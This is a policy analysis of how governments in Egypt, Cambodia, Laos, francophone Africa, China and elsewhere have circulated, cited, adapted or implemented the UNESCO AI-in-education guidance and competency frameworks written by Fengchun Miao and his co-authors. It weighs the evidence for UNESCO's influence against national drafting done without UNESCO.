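# How governments and universities have used UNESCO's AI-in-education guidance led by Fengchun Miao

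## What are the UNESCO documents, and how do they reach governments?

UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. It advises the ministries that legislate for schools but cannot legislate itself. Since 2021, much of its advice on artificial intelligence has come from its Unit for Technology and AI in Education, headed by Fengchun Miao. He has written five documents with various co-authors. Two deal with policy and regulation, one surveys school curricula, and two set out what teachers and students should learn about AI.

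### The documents and their authors

The series began before ChatGPT with *AI and education: guidance for policy-makers* (2021), a general introduction for ministries by Miao, Wayne Holmes, Ronghuai Huang and Hui Zhang. In 2022 Miao and Kelly Shiohira, of the South African organisation JET Education Services, mapped the AI curricula that governments had endorsed for their schools.

Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request, then came into mass use. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and UNESCO counted only one country that had issued regulations on generative AI by that July. UNESCO responded on 7 September with Miao and Holmes's *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023), a 44-page document on how the technology works, what is controversial about it and how governments might regulate it.

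Two competency frameworks followed a year later. A competency framework lists the knowledge, skills and values that a group of people should acquire, and ministries use it to design training, curricula and tests. *AI Competency Framework for Teachers* (Miao and Cukurova, 2024) describes 15 competencies, and *AI Competency Framework for Students* (Miao and Shiohira, 2024) describes 12 for school students. UNESCO (2024) launched both at its Digital Learning Week and said they were meant to guide countries. Only seven countries had an AI framework or training programme for teachers by 2022, according to the foreword of *Khung năng lực AI cho giáo viên* (UNESCO, 2025), the Vietnamese edition of the teacher framework.

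A fairly small group of people worked on these texts. Cukurova and Shiohira advised on the 2023 guidance before they co-wrote the frameworks. Five of the six outside experts who supported the drafting of the teacher framework had also advised on the 2023 guidance. TAL Education Group, a Chinese education company, gave money for the teacher framework. Miao and Holmes had earlier cited the company's MathGPT as an example of a language model built for education.

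None of the five documents binds a state or commits UNESCO. The credits page of the Vietnamese edition has a notice that the ideas belong to the authors, and UNESCO's *إرشادات استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي في التعليم والبحث* (2024), the Arabic edition of the 2023 guidance, has the same notice. The documents therefore have lower standing than UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021), which Miao and Holmes took as their foundation. Member states voted to adopt the Recommendation, although it is not binding law either.

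### What a ministry can take from the 2023 guidance

Miao and Holmes propose seven steps for governments:

1. Join an international or regional data protection regime, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or write a national one.
2. Adopt, revise and fund a national AI strategy that covers the whole of government.
3. Put specific regulations on the ethics of AI into force.
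4. Adjust or enforce copyright law so that it deals with AI-generated content.
5. Write a regulatory framework for generative AI.
6. Train people to use generative AI properly in education and research.
7. Consider what generative AI will do to education and research in the long term.

Most of these steps lie outside an education minister's powers, because data protection, copyright and national strategy usually belong to other departments. Only the last two are plainly about education. The chapters that follow are more useful to an education ministry. In them, Miao and Holmes assign duties to government regulators, companies that provide the tools, institutions that use them and individual users, and then list policy measures for schools and universities. The 2024 frameworks take up two of those measures, developing learners' AI competencies and preparing teachers and researchers to use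 generative AI.

The advice on a minimum age drew the most attention, and Euronews (2023) called it a world first. It covers only *independent conversations* with a generative AI platform. Miao and Holmes ask countries to debate publicly the age at which children may have these conversations, and say it should be no lower than 13. They note that ChatGPT's terms of use already used that figure, that it comes from a 1998 American child-privacy law, and that many commentators think it is too young. Each country would also have to decide whether to accept a child's own statement of age.

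Short accounts of the guidance left out much of this. UNESCO's launch announcement, reproduced in its online library GCED Clearinghouse, has the heading "An age limit of 13", and China Daily (2023) reported a limit of 13 for the use of AI tools in the classroom. A teacher who puts a chatbot on the board and questions it together with a class of ten-year-olds would break the rule as China Daily reported it, but Miao and Holmes were concerned with children who talk to a chatbot alone.

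### The two grids

The teacher framework is a grid of five aspects and three levels of progression. Each cell holds one competency.

| Level | Human-centred mindset | Ethics of AI | AI foundations and applications | AI pedagogy | AI for professional development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Human agency | Ethical principles | Basic AI techniques and applications | AI-assisted teaching | AI enabling lifelong professional learning |
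| Deepen | Human accountability | Safe and responsible use | Application skills | AI–pedagogy integration | AI to enhance organisational learning |
| Create | Social responsibility | Co-creating ethical rules | Creating with AI | AI-enhanced pedagogical transformation | AI to support professional transformation |

In *Human-centred AI competency development*, the slides for his June 2026 keynote, Miao treats the Acquire level as basic AI literacy for every teacher, Deepen as a goal for master teachers and Create as a goal for experts. A ministry with little money could therefore adopt only the Acquire level and still follow the framework.

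The cell where Ethics of AI meets Deepen shows how a ministry would work with the grid. Its competency is safe and responsible use, which has three training goals. Teachers should know the main threats to AI safety and be able to distinguish safety built into a tool from safety that depends on how people use it. They should know the typical legal duties of AI users. They should also comply with the regulations that apply in their country and to their job.

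A trainer has to fill in the third goal with the national data protection law, the rules on pupils' records and whatever the ministry has decided about chatbots. In Miao's assessment template for the Deepen level, the local authority likewise has to adapt the specification to its own teachers and turn the framework's examples into test items, and the grading criteria are marked "To be defined". The teacher framework is closer to a guide for writing a national standard than to a standard itself, and Miao and Cukurova present it as a global reference for that purpose. In their last chapter, they list what governments still have to do: regulate AI and vet the tools, create the conditions for using them, write a local framework, organise training and build assessments. Miao adds that nobody should hold teachers accountable for conditions beyond their duties.

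The student grid has four aspects and its own names for the levels.

| Level | Human-centred mindset | Ethics of AI | AI techniques and applications | AI system design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Human agency | Embodied ethics | AI foundations | Problem scoping |
| Apply | Human accountability | Safe and responsible use | Application skills | Architecture design |
| Create | AI society citizenship | Ethics by design | Creating AI tools | Iteration and feedback loops |

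"Embodied ethics" means students work through real dilemmas until the principles become their own. "Problem scoping" includes judging when AI should not be used. The expectations rise quickly after that. Miao says all students should have mastered the Apply level by the time they finish, and its goals include data modelling, age-appropriate programming and the architecture of an AI system. The Create level is for extended and elective courses. A country that adopts this grid commits itself to teaching a good deal of computer science along with the ethics.

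### Translations

Ministry officials need these documents in a language they can read. UNESCO's open licence lets anyone translate them without asking permission, and three kinds of translator have done so.

UNESCO is the main publisher of the documents. The 2023 guidance exists in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian (*Руководство по использованию генеративного искусственного интеллекта в образовании и научных исследованиях*). Both competency frameworks exist in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese. UNESCO often relies on outside academics for translations. Mohamed Sedky, a professor of AI at Staffordshire University in Britain, translated the Arabic edition, and Ghadah Almutairy, who teaches computer science education at a Saudi university, checked the language. Miao's slides also list Almutairy among people who have built tools and training courses based on the frameworks.

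State bodies are involved to varying degrees. Phan Văn Quyết translated the teacher framework into Vietnamese, and Nguyễn Văn Giang revised the translation. A working group of the Vietnam Institute of Educational Sciences then edited the text under the institute's director, Lê Anh Vinh. The institute belongs to the education ministry, so people who advise the Vietnamese government on schools went through the framework in detail. UNESCO also published a student framework in Vietnamese, *Khung năng lực AI cho học sinh* (2025).

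Taiwan is not a member of UNESCO, but its education ministry's resource centre for academic ethics used the open licence to translate the full 2023 guidance into traditional Chinese, as *教育與研究之生成式人工智慧應用指引*. The centre added a notice that the content does not represent its own position or that of the authorities, and it told readers to follow the law in force when they read the text.

Volunteers are the third group. In February 2025 Lê Trung Nghĩa, of the open educational resources organisation InOER, posted his own Vietnamese version of the teacher framework on Zenodo, a public research archive. *Khung năng lực AI cho giáo viên* (Nghia, 2025) has 543 recorded downloads, but the record does not show who read it.

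### Seminars and courses

The second, more direct channel is the G77+China project, funded by China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. UNESCO uses the money to help governments write digital and AI competency frameworks for teachers and students. All 137 members of the group are eligible for the project, which combines regional seminars with support for individual countries.

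UNESCO held five two-day seminars. The first was online, for the Arab states, on 22–23 April 2024. The second was in Dakar, for French- and Portuguese-speaking African countries, on 28–29 October 2024. The other three were held between 28 April and 12 December 2025. Two were online, one for Asia and the Pacific and one for English-speaking Africa, and the third, for Latin America and the Caribbean, could be attended in Montevideo or online.

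By June 2026 Miao put the total at more than 1,500 policy-makers from around 130 countries. The seminars reached many countries but few officials in each, averaging about 300 people per seminar and eleven or twelve per country. Miao describes these officials as "trained", though two days, mostly online, can do little more than acquaint them with the grids and with colleagues who face the same task. The country support matters more for what a ministry eventually writes, and Miao links the project to over 50 countries that are developing or completing national frameworks.

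The documents also reach countries outside the project in other ways. Latvia's national commission for UNESCO offers teachers a free online course on the teacher framework, with support from the education ministry and the State Education Development Agency. *UNESCO Framework on Artificial Intelligence Competencies for Educators in Latvia* (Krasavina, 2026) describes five short video lectures, each on one competency, with methodological materials for teachers of any subject. The course is an introduction to the framework, whose full grid has fifteen competencies.

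### Download rankings and the four levels of uptake

Miao also measures reach by downloads. His slides rank six documents, the five above and an earlier one from 2019. Two have ranked first and second for 18 months and, judging by publication dates, seem to be the competency frameworks of September 2024. A third ranked first for a year and then third for 18 months, which fits the publication date of the 2023 guidance. A fourth has stayed in the top ten for more than three years, and the other two have stayed in the top thirty for as long. Some Spanish and Portuguese editions also reached the top ten on their own.

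These are UNESCO's own figures about its publications. They are good evidence that the AI documents attract more readers than most of what the agency publishes. But they give only a rank, so they don't show how many people read the documents or whether those readers were ministers' advisers or students.

This report distinguishes four kinds of uptake. *Circulation* means that people translate or download a document, or that UNESCO presents it to officials. *Citation* means that a policy or study names the document, whether or not it uses the content. *Adaptation* means that a national text uses the document's structure, competencies or rules, with changes for local use. *Implementation* means that teachers receive training, schools teach the lessons or authorities enforce the rules under the adapted text.

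Each level needs its own evidence, because each requires a further decision. An official can attend a seminar and then draft a policy from European Union material. A ministry can name UNESCO in a preamble and then write quite different rules. It can also copy all fifteen competencies without ever paying for a trainer or, as Miao's template permits, without deciding how to grade the test. The Taiwanese edition shows only that a government body circulated the document, and an attached notice warns against reading it as anything more. The Latvian course goes further because it offers teachers instruction, but showing how many have learned from it would require enrolment and completion figures.

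Similarity between two texts can also mislead. A country that sets a minimum age of 13 for chatbots may have followed Miao and Holmes, or it may have taken the number from ChatGPT's terms of use or the American law behind them. Counting the rule as adaptation would call for more specific evidence, such as a reference to the guidance, the phrase about independent conversations, or a record that UNESCO helped draft the rule.

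## Which governments have built national frameworks from them?

In his June 2026 keynote, Miao described adoption of the competency frameworks as going "from 7 to more than 50 countries". He named only Egypt, China and Cambodia.

### The count of fifty

The two numbers measure different things. The seven countries counted in 2022 already had a framework or a training programme for teachers. The fifty only had to be working on a framework, apparently for either teachers or students, since the G77+China project covers both. A government with an official AI curriculum for pupils in 2022, like those Miao and Shiohira mapped that year, would not have been among the seven unless it also had something for teachers.

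Miao describes the fifty as "developing or completing" frameworks, which could describe a ministry that has held one workshop or one that has a full draft. Even a ministry that is "completing" a framework hasn't finished it. The slides don't show how many of the fifty have a document that a teacher could read, and "adoption" is too strong a word for those without one.

Miao does not list the countries, and UNESCO does not seem to have published a list, which would settle much of this question. The Chinese texts he links to come from Guangdong province, so even "national" is a loose description. Lebanon shows why the missing list matters. In October 2025 CRDP (2025), the Lebanese centre in charge of the national curriculum, published an AI competency framework for students and teachers. The centre's president presented it as part of a curriculum reform with nine competencies that run across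 all subjects, including digital literacy. Lebanon may well be one of the fifty countries, but it is unclear whether its framework draws on UNESCO's grids, so Lebanon cannot be placed on the scale from circulation to implementation.

The number of governments working on AI frameworks has very probably risen a lot since 2022, but ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year, and many ministries would have started work on AI without prompting from UNESCO. A better comparison would be the number of countries with a finished AI framework for teachers in 2022 and in 2026, with a list of those that used UNESCO's.

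### Egypt

Egypt is the best documented case. Mohamed Abdel Latif, the education minister, says the work began during UNESCO's Digital Learning Week in 2024, where UNESCO launched both competency frameworks. About a year later, his ministry and the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology endorsed an Egyptian framework for teachers, according to TechAfrica News' *Egypt Endorses National AI Competency Framework for Teachers with UNESCO* (2025). They endorsed it at a national workshop they organised with UNESCO's regional office in Cairo, which both ministers attended. Miao's slide only links to this article for Egypt, so it isn't independent evidence.

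Reporters disagreed about whether the workshop had launched the framework. *Egypt Unveils National AI Competency Framework for Teachers on World Teachers' Day*, a Ground News digest of another site's story, describes the event both as a workshop to validate the framework and as its launch. But Abdel Latif and UNESCO officials were still discussing plans for the launch on 2 June 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *Egypt, UNESCO discuss expanding cooperation on education reform* (2026). The launch came in July 2026, nine months after the endorsement in October 2025.

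In *Egypt Launches Nationally Contextualized AI Competency Framework for Teachers Under UNESCO Partnership*, Whitehead (2026) called Egypt one of the first countries in the world to launch such a framework. If that is right, most of the fifty were still some way from launching their own that summer.

Amr Talaat, the communications minister, said at the workshop that the framework was adapted from UNESCO's to fit Egypt's culture, its education system and the second edition of its National AI Strategy. Abdel Latif then named four pillars, which match the four aspects of UNESCO's student framework better than the five of its teacher framework.

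| Pillar named by Abdel Latif | Aspect of the student framework | Aspect of the teacher framework |
|---|---|---|
| Putting humans before technology | Human-centred mindset | Human-centred mindset |
| Ethical use of AI | Ethics of AI | Ethics of AI |
| Mastering AI technologies | AI techniques and applications | AI foundations and applications |
| Designing AI systems that serve educational objectives | AI system design | No equivalent |
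| Not mentioned | No equivalent | AI pedagogy |
| Not mentioned | No equivalent | AI for professional development |

There are three possible explanations. Egypt had just begun teaching AI to pupils, so the drafters may have wanted teachers to master the subject. The minister may have mixed up the two UNESCO documents in his speech. Or "designing AI systems" may be a loose description of AI pedagogy, which at its highest level includes building AI learning environments. If the first explanation is right, the change is large. AI pedagogy is the part of the teacher framework that covers how to teach with AI, and a history or Arabic teacher would probably use it more than system design.

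The pillars come from UNESCO on any of these readings. Together with Talaat's statement, they are enough to count Egypt as a case of adaptation. Neither minister is reported to have said how many of the fifteen competencies remain or whether Egypt kept the three levels.

It is also unclear who paid for the drafting. The most likely source is Technology-Enabled Open Schools for All, a project that UNESCO runs with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Nuria Sanz, the director of UNESCO's Cairo office, praised the project at the October workshop for supporting teacher training and remote learning centres, and Whitehead's article is tagged with the project's name. These connections make it reasonable to guess that Huawei's money helped fund the framework, but they do not prove it.

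Talaat also listed Huawei, along with HP Egypt, Microsoft and IBM, as a partner that will give teachers and students specialised training. This fits awkwardly with the Create level of UNESCO's original teacher framework, where Miao wants teachers to understand the importance of protecting people's well-being from "commercially-driven AI manipulation". Trainers employed by companies that sell AI have little reason to emphasise that risk.

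So far there is no record of teachers trained under the Egyptian framework. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Launches National AI Competency Framework for Teachers to Advance Digital Education* describes in general terms what such frameworks can do for teachers, with no timetable, budget or number of trainees. Several other Egyptian figures are easy to mistake for evidence of training:

- The open schools project had trained 300 Egyptian teachers by November 2023, as Morocco World News (2023) reported. They learned general digital skills, and UNESCO had not yet published its teacher framework.
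- More than 236,000 students enrolled in a programming and AI course, according to Cairo Governorate's *Egypt to add programming, AI to technical school curriculum in 2026*. They are pupils, and they study on a Japanese platform, Kiryo.
- The French University of Egypt began training its lecturers in April 2026, in line with UNESCO's teacher framework. Jumelages-Partenariats' *Egypt/EWU takes key step in integrating AI to serve higher education* (2026) places the training in a regional university project that the French foreign ministry funds. The staff teach at a university, and the organisers worked from UNESCO's text instead of the Egyptian one.

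Egypt also began AI lessons in the 2025/26 school year, but the ministry launched the framework for teachers only in the summer after it, so the first teachers of the subject had to manage without it. Training now has to compete with other needs. The minister's June meeting with UNESCO also dealt with crowded classrooms and a shortage of teachers in core subjects. Miao lists "more pressing priorities" among the barriers to AI in schools and advises governments to weigh AI against them before they promote it to teachers.

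### Cambodia and Laos

Cambodia is writing a single framework for AI and for information and communication technology (ICT) in general. On his slide, Miao describes UNESCO as supporting this work "through the $27M GPE funds", a grant from the Global Partnership for Education, which funds schooling in poorer countries. The $27.02 million grant pays for the whole of Strengthening Teacher Education Programmes in Cambodia (STEPCam), The Phnom Penh Post reported in February 2025. The framework is one part of that programme, which also supports tests of what primary pupils have learned, and nobody has published the framework's share of the money. UNESCO announced that STEPCam's second phase had begun on 7 August 2024 (Publicnow, 2024), about a month before UNESCO launched its own AI framework for teachers.

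Cambodia's framework has taken longer than expected. At the country's first summit on educational technology, in February 2025, UNESCO's programme manager Anders Lee presented the framework as work in progress with the education ministry, and its launch was expected that year. In June 2026, Miao still described Cambodia as having "started to develop" it. On 29 July, UNESCO's representative in Phnom Penh told the education minister that UNESCO was assisting the framework's implementation, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *MoEYS, UNESCO Review Progress of Cooperation in Education Sector* (2026).

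These descriptions are hard to reconcile. The representative works with the ministry and spoke later, so his description is the better guide to the current stage, and Miao's slide may have been out of date. But the state news agency gave no launch date or number of teachers, and officials often use "implementation" for any work on a project. Cambodia is probably at the adaptation stage, because UNESCO is developing the text with the ministry and presented its global frameworks at the summit as guidance for countries. A published Cambodian text would confirm this.

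Laos is at an earlier stage. UNESCO says on an undated project page that its Bangkok office "will lead the development" of a Lao framework for teachers, in collaboration with the Ministry of Education and Sports. The page cites UNESCO's global guidance as a source for the drafters, who are to adapt it to fit three Lao documents: a digital strategy for education for 2025–2035, a general competency framework for teachers and a set of ICT standards for teachers. It is unclear how far the work had got by 2026.

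### The francophone African pilots

The pilots in Benin, Burundi, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal grew out of a partnership between UNESCO and the Knowledge and Innovation Exchange (KIX) Africa 21 Hub, which shares education research among African countries. The partners had already organised a seminar in Dakar, and UNESCO based the programme on both competency frameworks and the earlier guidance documents (UNESCO, 2024). Within a year they were helping the four countries to write national frameworks for teachers and students, according to TechAfrica News' *UNESCO Partners with KIX Africa 21 Hub to Embed AI Skills* (2025). This is the clearest sign that a seminar led to drafting, although it doesn't show that the officials who went to Dakar later worked on the frameworks.

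Côte d'Ivoire had made the most progress by October 2025. It held its first workshop on 15–17 September, with more than 40 participants. The drafters started from the country's existing ICT framework for teachers, which UNESCO had also helped to write. They plan to add AI and extend the framework to pupils and administrators, all in a single document. UNESCO has separate AI frameworks for teachers and students, neither of which was written for administrators.

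Benin sent a delegation to the Ivorian workshop, and its Ministry of Early Childhood and Primary Education has committed to a framework for AI and digital skills, in line with a national strategy for AI and big data. About Burundi and Senegal, TechAfrica News reported only that they are pilot countries and that technical teams in all four countries are defining the core competencies.

The teams work in four domains: technological mastery, innovative pedagogy, digital citizenship and ethical understanding. Technology, pedagogy and ethics have counterparts in UNESCO's teacher framework, but any text on the subject would probably cover them, so the overlap is weak evidence that the teams drew on it. Côte d'Ivoire seems to have begun adapting the UNESCO documents. It is safer to say only that the documents have circulated in the other three countries, where UNESCO has presented them to officials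 but no draft has appeared. Those countries' progress in 2026 is also unclear.

The pilots also include translating digital learning resources into national languages. Côte d'Ivoire had already chosen its priority languages and started to translate storybooks. A report that the pilots are "under way" may refer to this translation work, which could reach classrooms but has nothing to do with AI competencies.

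### Assistance or persuasion?

UNESCO helped produce the frameworks of all seven countries, from Egypt to Senegal, which seriously weakens them as evidence of the documents' influence. If UNESCO's Bangkok office leads the drafting in Laos, any similarity between the Lao text and Miao and Cukurova's grid will mainly reflect the same organisation's work on both. A ministry may commit itself to little by accepting this help, because it is free to shelve the document afterwards. In Cambodia, the help also came as part of a large grant for teacher education, and a ministry that wants the grant has little reason to object to one part of it. UNESCO's staff also have an incentive to get frameworks endorsed, because they must report results to funders.

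The usual reply is that the ministries had no framework before and asked for help, and there is some evidence that they asked. Khmer Post Asia's *Courtesy Meeting and Discussion with UNESCO Cambodia on the AI Competency Framework* reports that the Cambodian education minister, Hang Chuon Naron, stressed the need for a clear framework for using AI in teacher training. However, the meeting took place after the February 2025 summit, when UNESCO and the ministry were already working on the text, and Khmer Post Asia names UNESCO as its source. The minister's specific requests were for UNESCO to support a digital library, the use of technology in the PISA school tests and regional studies.

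National strategies are better evidence that the demand came from the governments. Egypt tied its framework to its National AI Strategy, and Benin's ministry did the same with its strategy for AI and big data. Cambodia had made digital education a priority for schools before UNESCO published either competency framework. These governments wanted to act on AI or digital skills, and UNESCO provided a structure, some staff and in some cases money.

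Laos and Côte d'Ivoire had no AI framework before, but both had ICT standards for teachers and could have tried to extend them alone. Côte d'Ivoire went back to UNESCO, which had helped with its earlier standards. It may have been satisfied with that help, or it may lack people who can do the work without it. These explanations would mean very different things for UNESCO's influence.

The objection is strongest against the claim that governments compared UNESCO's frameworks with others and found them the most convincing, since none of the seven cases shows such a comparison. It matters less for what the national texts contain, because a ministry that accepts a structure from UNESCO's staff still ends up with that structure, and its trainers and examiners may use it for years. Egypt comes closest to acting on its own conviction, because two ministers defended the framework in public and it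 was changed to suit a national strategy. It would be more convincing than public statements if Egypt paid to train its teachers under the framework from its own budget, or if Cambodia continued such training after the STEPCam grant ran out. Assistance would then no longer be enough to explain the adoption.

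## Have countries that wrote their own rules and curricula followed UNESCO?

China is a better test of UNESCO's influence than Egypt or Cambodia because it helps pay for the G77+China project instead of receiving help from it, and there is no sign that UNESCO staff drafted China's texts. If Chinese officials borrowed from Miao's documents, they probably did so because they found them useful.

There is little evidence that countries that wrote their own rules and curricula followed UNESCO. One province names UNESCO's teacher framework as a source but organises its own framework quite differently. The national framework for students shares some of UNESCO's ideas but little of its structure.

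### Guangdong and Beijing

Miao's slide on local frameworks links to five texts from two Chinese authorities. Three are from Guangdong, a southern province, and date from March 2025: curriculum guidelines, an AI framework for students and one for teachers. The other two are Beijing's curriculum guidelines from June 2025 and its plan for AI in schools from July. The slide illustrates Miao's advice that governments write a local framework, but it doesn't show that the Chinese drafters were following that advice. It is unclear whether any of the five texts cites UNESCO.

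Guangdong's teacher framework has five areas, and UNESCO's has five aspects. In *Guangdong unveils new pilot documents to foster AI-powered education*, Li lists Guangdong's areas as AI awareness, educational philosophy, knowledge and skills, practical classroom applications, and social responsibility. Two of these correspond to UNESCO's AI foundations and AI pedagogy, but any AI framework for teachers would be expected to include both. Professional development is one of UNESCO's aspects but is not a separate area in Guangdong's framework. Li does not mention UNESCO in the account of the launch.

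Beijing's guidelines resemble UNESCO's student framework even less. Miao's table of the curriculum shows four strands across five grade bands. The strands are the foundations of AI, its applications, the methods that make it work, and ethics and society. Three of the four are mainly technical, whereas half of the aspects in UNESCO's framework concern values and ethics. UNESCO also gives an entire aspect to "AI system design", which is a single topic in Beijing's curriculum. UNESCO and Beijing agree that ethics belongs in every year of school, and Beijing's pupils study "AI and humanity" from grade 1.

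Beijing's drafters also had Chinese standards to work from. Miao shows in the same slides that China's national computing standard for grades 10–12 already included AI foundations, and that the 2022 standard for grades 1–9 had a module on AI and society. UNESCO published its student framework in 2024.

Guangdong and Beijing have both gone further towards implementation than any of the seven countries that UNESCO helped. Guangdong requires at least six hours of AI education a year in grades 1 to 4 and ten in grades 5 and 6 (Zheng, 2025, *Guangdong launches AI education from early age*). Beijing requires at least eight class hours a year in primary and middle schools (Yang, 2025, *Beijing schools to launch AI classes*). Schools can plan a timetable around these requirements, though they don't show how many lessons have been taught. They show that China is serious about teaching AI, but not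 that it is teaching UNESCO's version of the subject.

### Zhejiang names UNESCO

The clearest Chinese citation comes from Zhejiang, an eastern province that Miao's slide leaves out. In August 2025, Zhejiang's education department issued one AI literacy framework for school teachers and another for university teachers. The department cites UNESCO's teacher framework as a source in both introductions. In the school version, the UNESCO framework is listed after two guides from the national ministry, in the same sentence as unnamed "domestic and foreign" frameworks.

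The department's frameworks have a different structure from UNESCO's grid. They have three parts, basic literacy, ethical norms and applied literacy, with no levels for teachers to progress through. The applied part of the school version instead divides teachers' work in teaching, research and class management into 12 main scenarios and 31 specific ones, with ethical requirements alongside them.

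Some of the content is closer to UNESCO's, including the expectation that teachers check what AI produces, understand what people do better than machines, and manage the relationship between teacher, AI and student, which Miao calls the core of AI in education. Professional development is also included, as one heading under basic literacy.

In other parts of the school version, the department describes taking attendance by face recognition, monitoring the emotional state of pupils who need special support, and analysing what pupils say in class and online to assess their values. It says teachers should ask guardians before collecting data such as facial expressions, anonymise the data and have people review the results. Even with these conditions, such uses are hard to reconcile with a UNESCO framework that Miao subtitles "Towards rights-based autonomous use of AI in education". Zhejiang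 clearly cites UNESCO but is a weak example of a government adapting its guidance.

### The national framework of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 China's Ministry of Education released an AI literacy framework for all primary and secondary students. *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》* (Tang and Liu, 2026) lists the framework's four dimensions and twelve indicators in full. The right-hand column below gives the nearest competency in UNESCO's student framework.

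| Dimension | Chinese indicator | Nearest UNESCO competency |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Putting people first | Human agency; human accountability |
| Values | Sustainable development | None, though climate is one of UNESCO's principles |
| Knowledge | Basic principles of AI | AI foundations |
| Knowledge | AI and the development of society | AI society citizenship (loosely) |
| Skills | Defining and breaking down problems | Problem scoping |
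| Skills | Interacting with AI and guiding it | Application skills (loosely) |
| Skills | Checking and evaluating content | None |
| Skills | Reflecting on practice and improving it | Iteration and feedback loops (loosely) |
| Thinking | Computational thinking | None |
| Thinking | Systems thinking | None |
| Thinking | Critical thinking | None, though it is one of UNESCO's principles |
| Thinking | Innovative thinking | None |

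UNESCO's framework also has twelve items, but the shared total isn't meaningful because the two frameworks count differently. UNESCO divides each of four aspects into three levels and counts a separate competency at each level. The Chinese ministry lists twelve indicators and sets requirements for each at primary, junior secondary and senior secondary school, which would make 36 items if counted UNESCO's way.

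The framework's first value is the closest match to UNESCO's guidance. Zhang (2026), in *人工智能素养框架发布 第一条为何强调“以人为本”*, quotes its requirement that people make the final decision on key matters and bear the responsibility. UNESCO divides this idea into human agency and human accountability. The ministry's "core idea", human leadership when people and machines work together, is also close to Miao's argument that students should learn to control AI. But concern for human control is common in AI policy, so this similarity alone doesn't show that the ministry drew on UNESCO.

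The ministry's three stages also resemble UNESCO's levels, which are Understand, Apply and Create. The ministry stresses experience in primary school, understanding and application in junior secondary, and innovation in senior secondary. *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024), an earlier ministry notice, set out a similar progression in which the youngest pupils simply experience AI and the oldest ideally complete creative projects. The notice is dated two months after UNESCO launched its framework, so the ministry could have borrowed the idea. But curricula in many subjects move from experience to creation, and the Chinese stages are based on pupils' age rather than on mastery, as UNESCO's are.

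The largest difference is that UNESCO expects every student to learn some programming and AI architecture, while the four Chinese skills are about working with AI on a real problem: stating the task, guiding the tool, judging the result and improving it. Xiong Zhang, a professor at Beihang University whom Zhang interviewed, warned against narrowing AI education to programming drills. The ministry defines AI literacy differently from UNESCO, but this does not mean less technical education overall, because China still teaches programming and algorithms in its computing curriculum.

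The ministry cites only domestic sources in the notice, which the education news channel 微言教育 (2026) published in full. It names a plan for building a strong education system by 2035 and the education plan for the current five-year period, but not UNESCO. This omission is weak evidence that the ministry didn't draw on UNESCO's guidance, because Chinese education texts routinely open with Party and state plans. *教师生成式人工智能应用指引*, a national guide for teachers on generative AI, also opens this way.

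The ministry's question-and-answer text is a little more telling, since there an official had to explain where the framework came from. Jiao (2026), in *教育部基础教育司负责人就《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》答记者问*, records three reasons:

- The Party leadership had called for AI education at every stage of school.
- Local authorities were teaching AI without clear goals or requirements for each stage.
- Several countries had put AI literacy into their core school education.

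In the third answer, the official talked about starting from Chinese conditions and offering a "Chinese solution" to the rest of the world, but did not mention UNESCO, although this was an obvious place to do so. Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026) gives the same account in English.

The drafters very likely knew UNESCO's frameworks, which Chinese academics were discussing in print by early 2025. They may have borrowed the idea of human accountability or problem scoping, but the wording and structure don't establish this, and the ministry doesn't claim it. On this evidence, the national framework doesn't count even as a case of citing UNESCO.

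The text does, however, require provinces to include AI literacy in their assessments of school quality and in each student's overall evaluation, monitor it regularly, and add it to teacher training. Tang and Liu report that the ministry also warned schools against turning the stage requirements into new exam targets. If UNESCO's ideas did shape the text, the orders to provinces would bring them into far more classrooms than UNESCO's own seminars could.

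### Tracing the age rule

Miao and Holmes advised that children under 13 should not have independent conversations with generative AI. This advice is easier to trace than a broad principle because it has a specific age and a precise scope.

China set its own limits in May 2025. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) bars primary pupils from using open-ended content generation on their own, but lets teachers use it as a classroom aid. Middle-school students may explore the logic of generated content "to a moderate extent". High-school students may do exploratory learning that includes the technical principles.

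The guide gives no age and does not mention UNESCO, but in practice its limit falls at nearly the same age as UNESCO's, because Chinese children usually finish primary school at about 12. Like Miao and Holmes, it also distinguishes between a child using the tool alone and a teacher using it in class. This is the strongest parallel between a Miao-led document and a national Chinese text.

This similarity doesn't show that the committee followed UNESCO, since any committee that wanted to protect young children without banning the technology could easily arrive at the same distinction. The Chinese rule also concerns open-ended generation, whereas Miao and Holmes were concerned with conversation. Elsewhere in its guide, the committee suggests that younger pupils talk to virtual characters in AI picture books, and that students confide in an AI assistant about anxiety under the guidance of teachers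 and parents. Officials working from the UNESCO text would probably have explained how these uses fit with a limit on conversations.

Hong Kong, which runs its own school system, also varies its guidance on AI by school stage. In teaching notes for a trial primary curriculum, its Education Bureau introduces the youngest pupils to AI tools through demonstrations and under a teacher's guidance. Older primary pupils may use AI for learning while teachers monitor and guide them. The notes don't include a minimum age of 13 either. A rule based on grade is easier for schools to apply than one based on age, since a single class can contain children on both sides of 13. An age rule suits companies deciding who may open an account.

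### Public bodies that pass the frameworks on

Public bodies elsewhere have circulated the frameworks without adopting them. UNESCO New Zealand, the country's national commission for UNESCO, presents both on its website as guides for countries, but its job is to promote UNESCO's work. In France, the regional education authority in Grenoble hosts the *Référentiel de compétences en IA pour les apprenants*, the French edition of the student framework. Being on an official site gives the text some standing, but hosting it does not commit the authority to following it.

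### The OECD and European Commission framework

On 18 June 2026, the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, launched an AI literacy framework for schools that competes with UNESCO's guidance. It has nineteen competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it.

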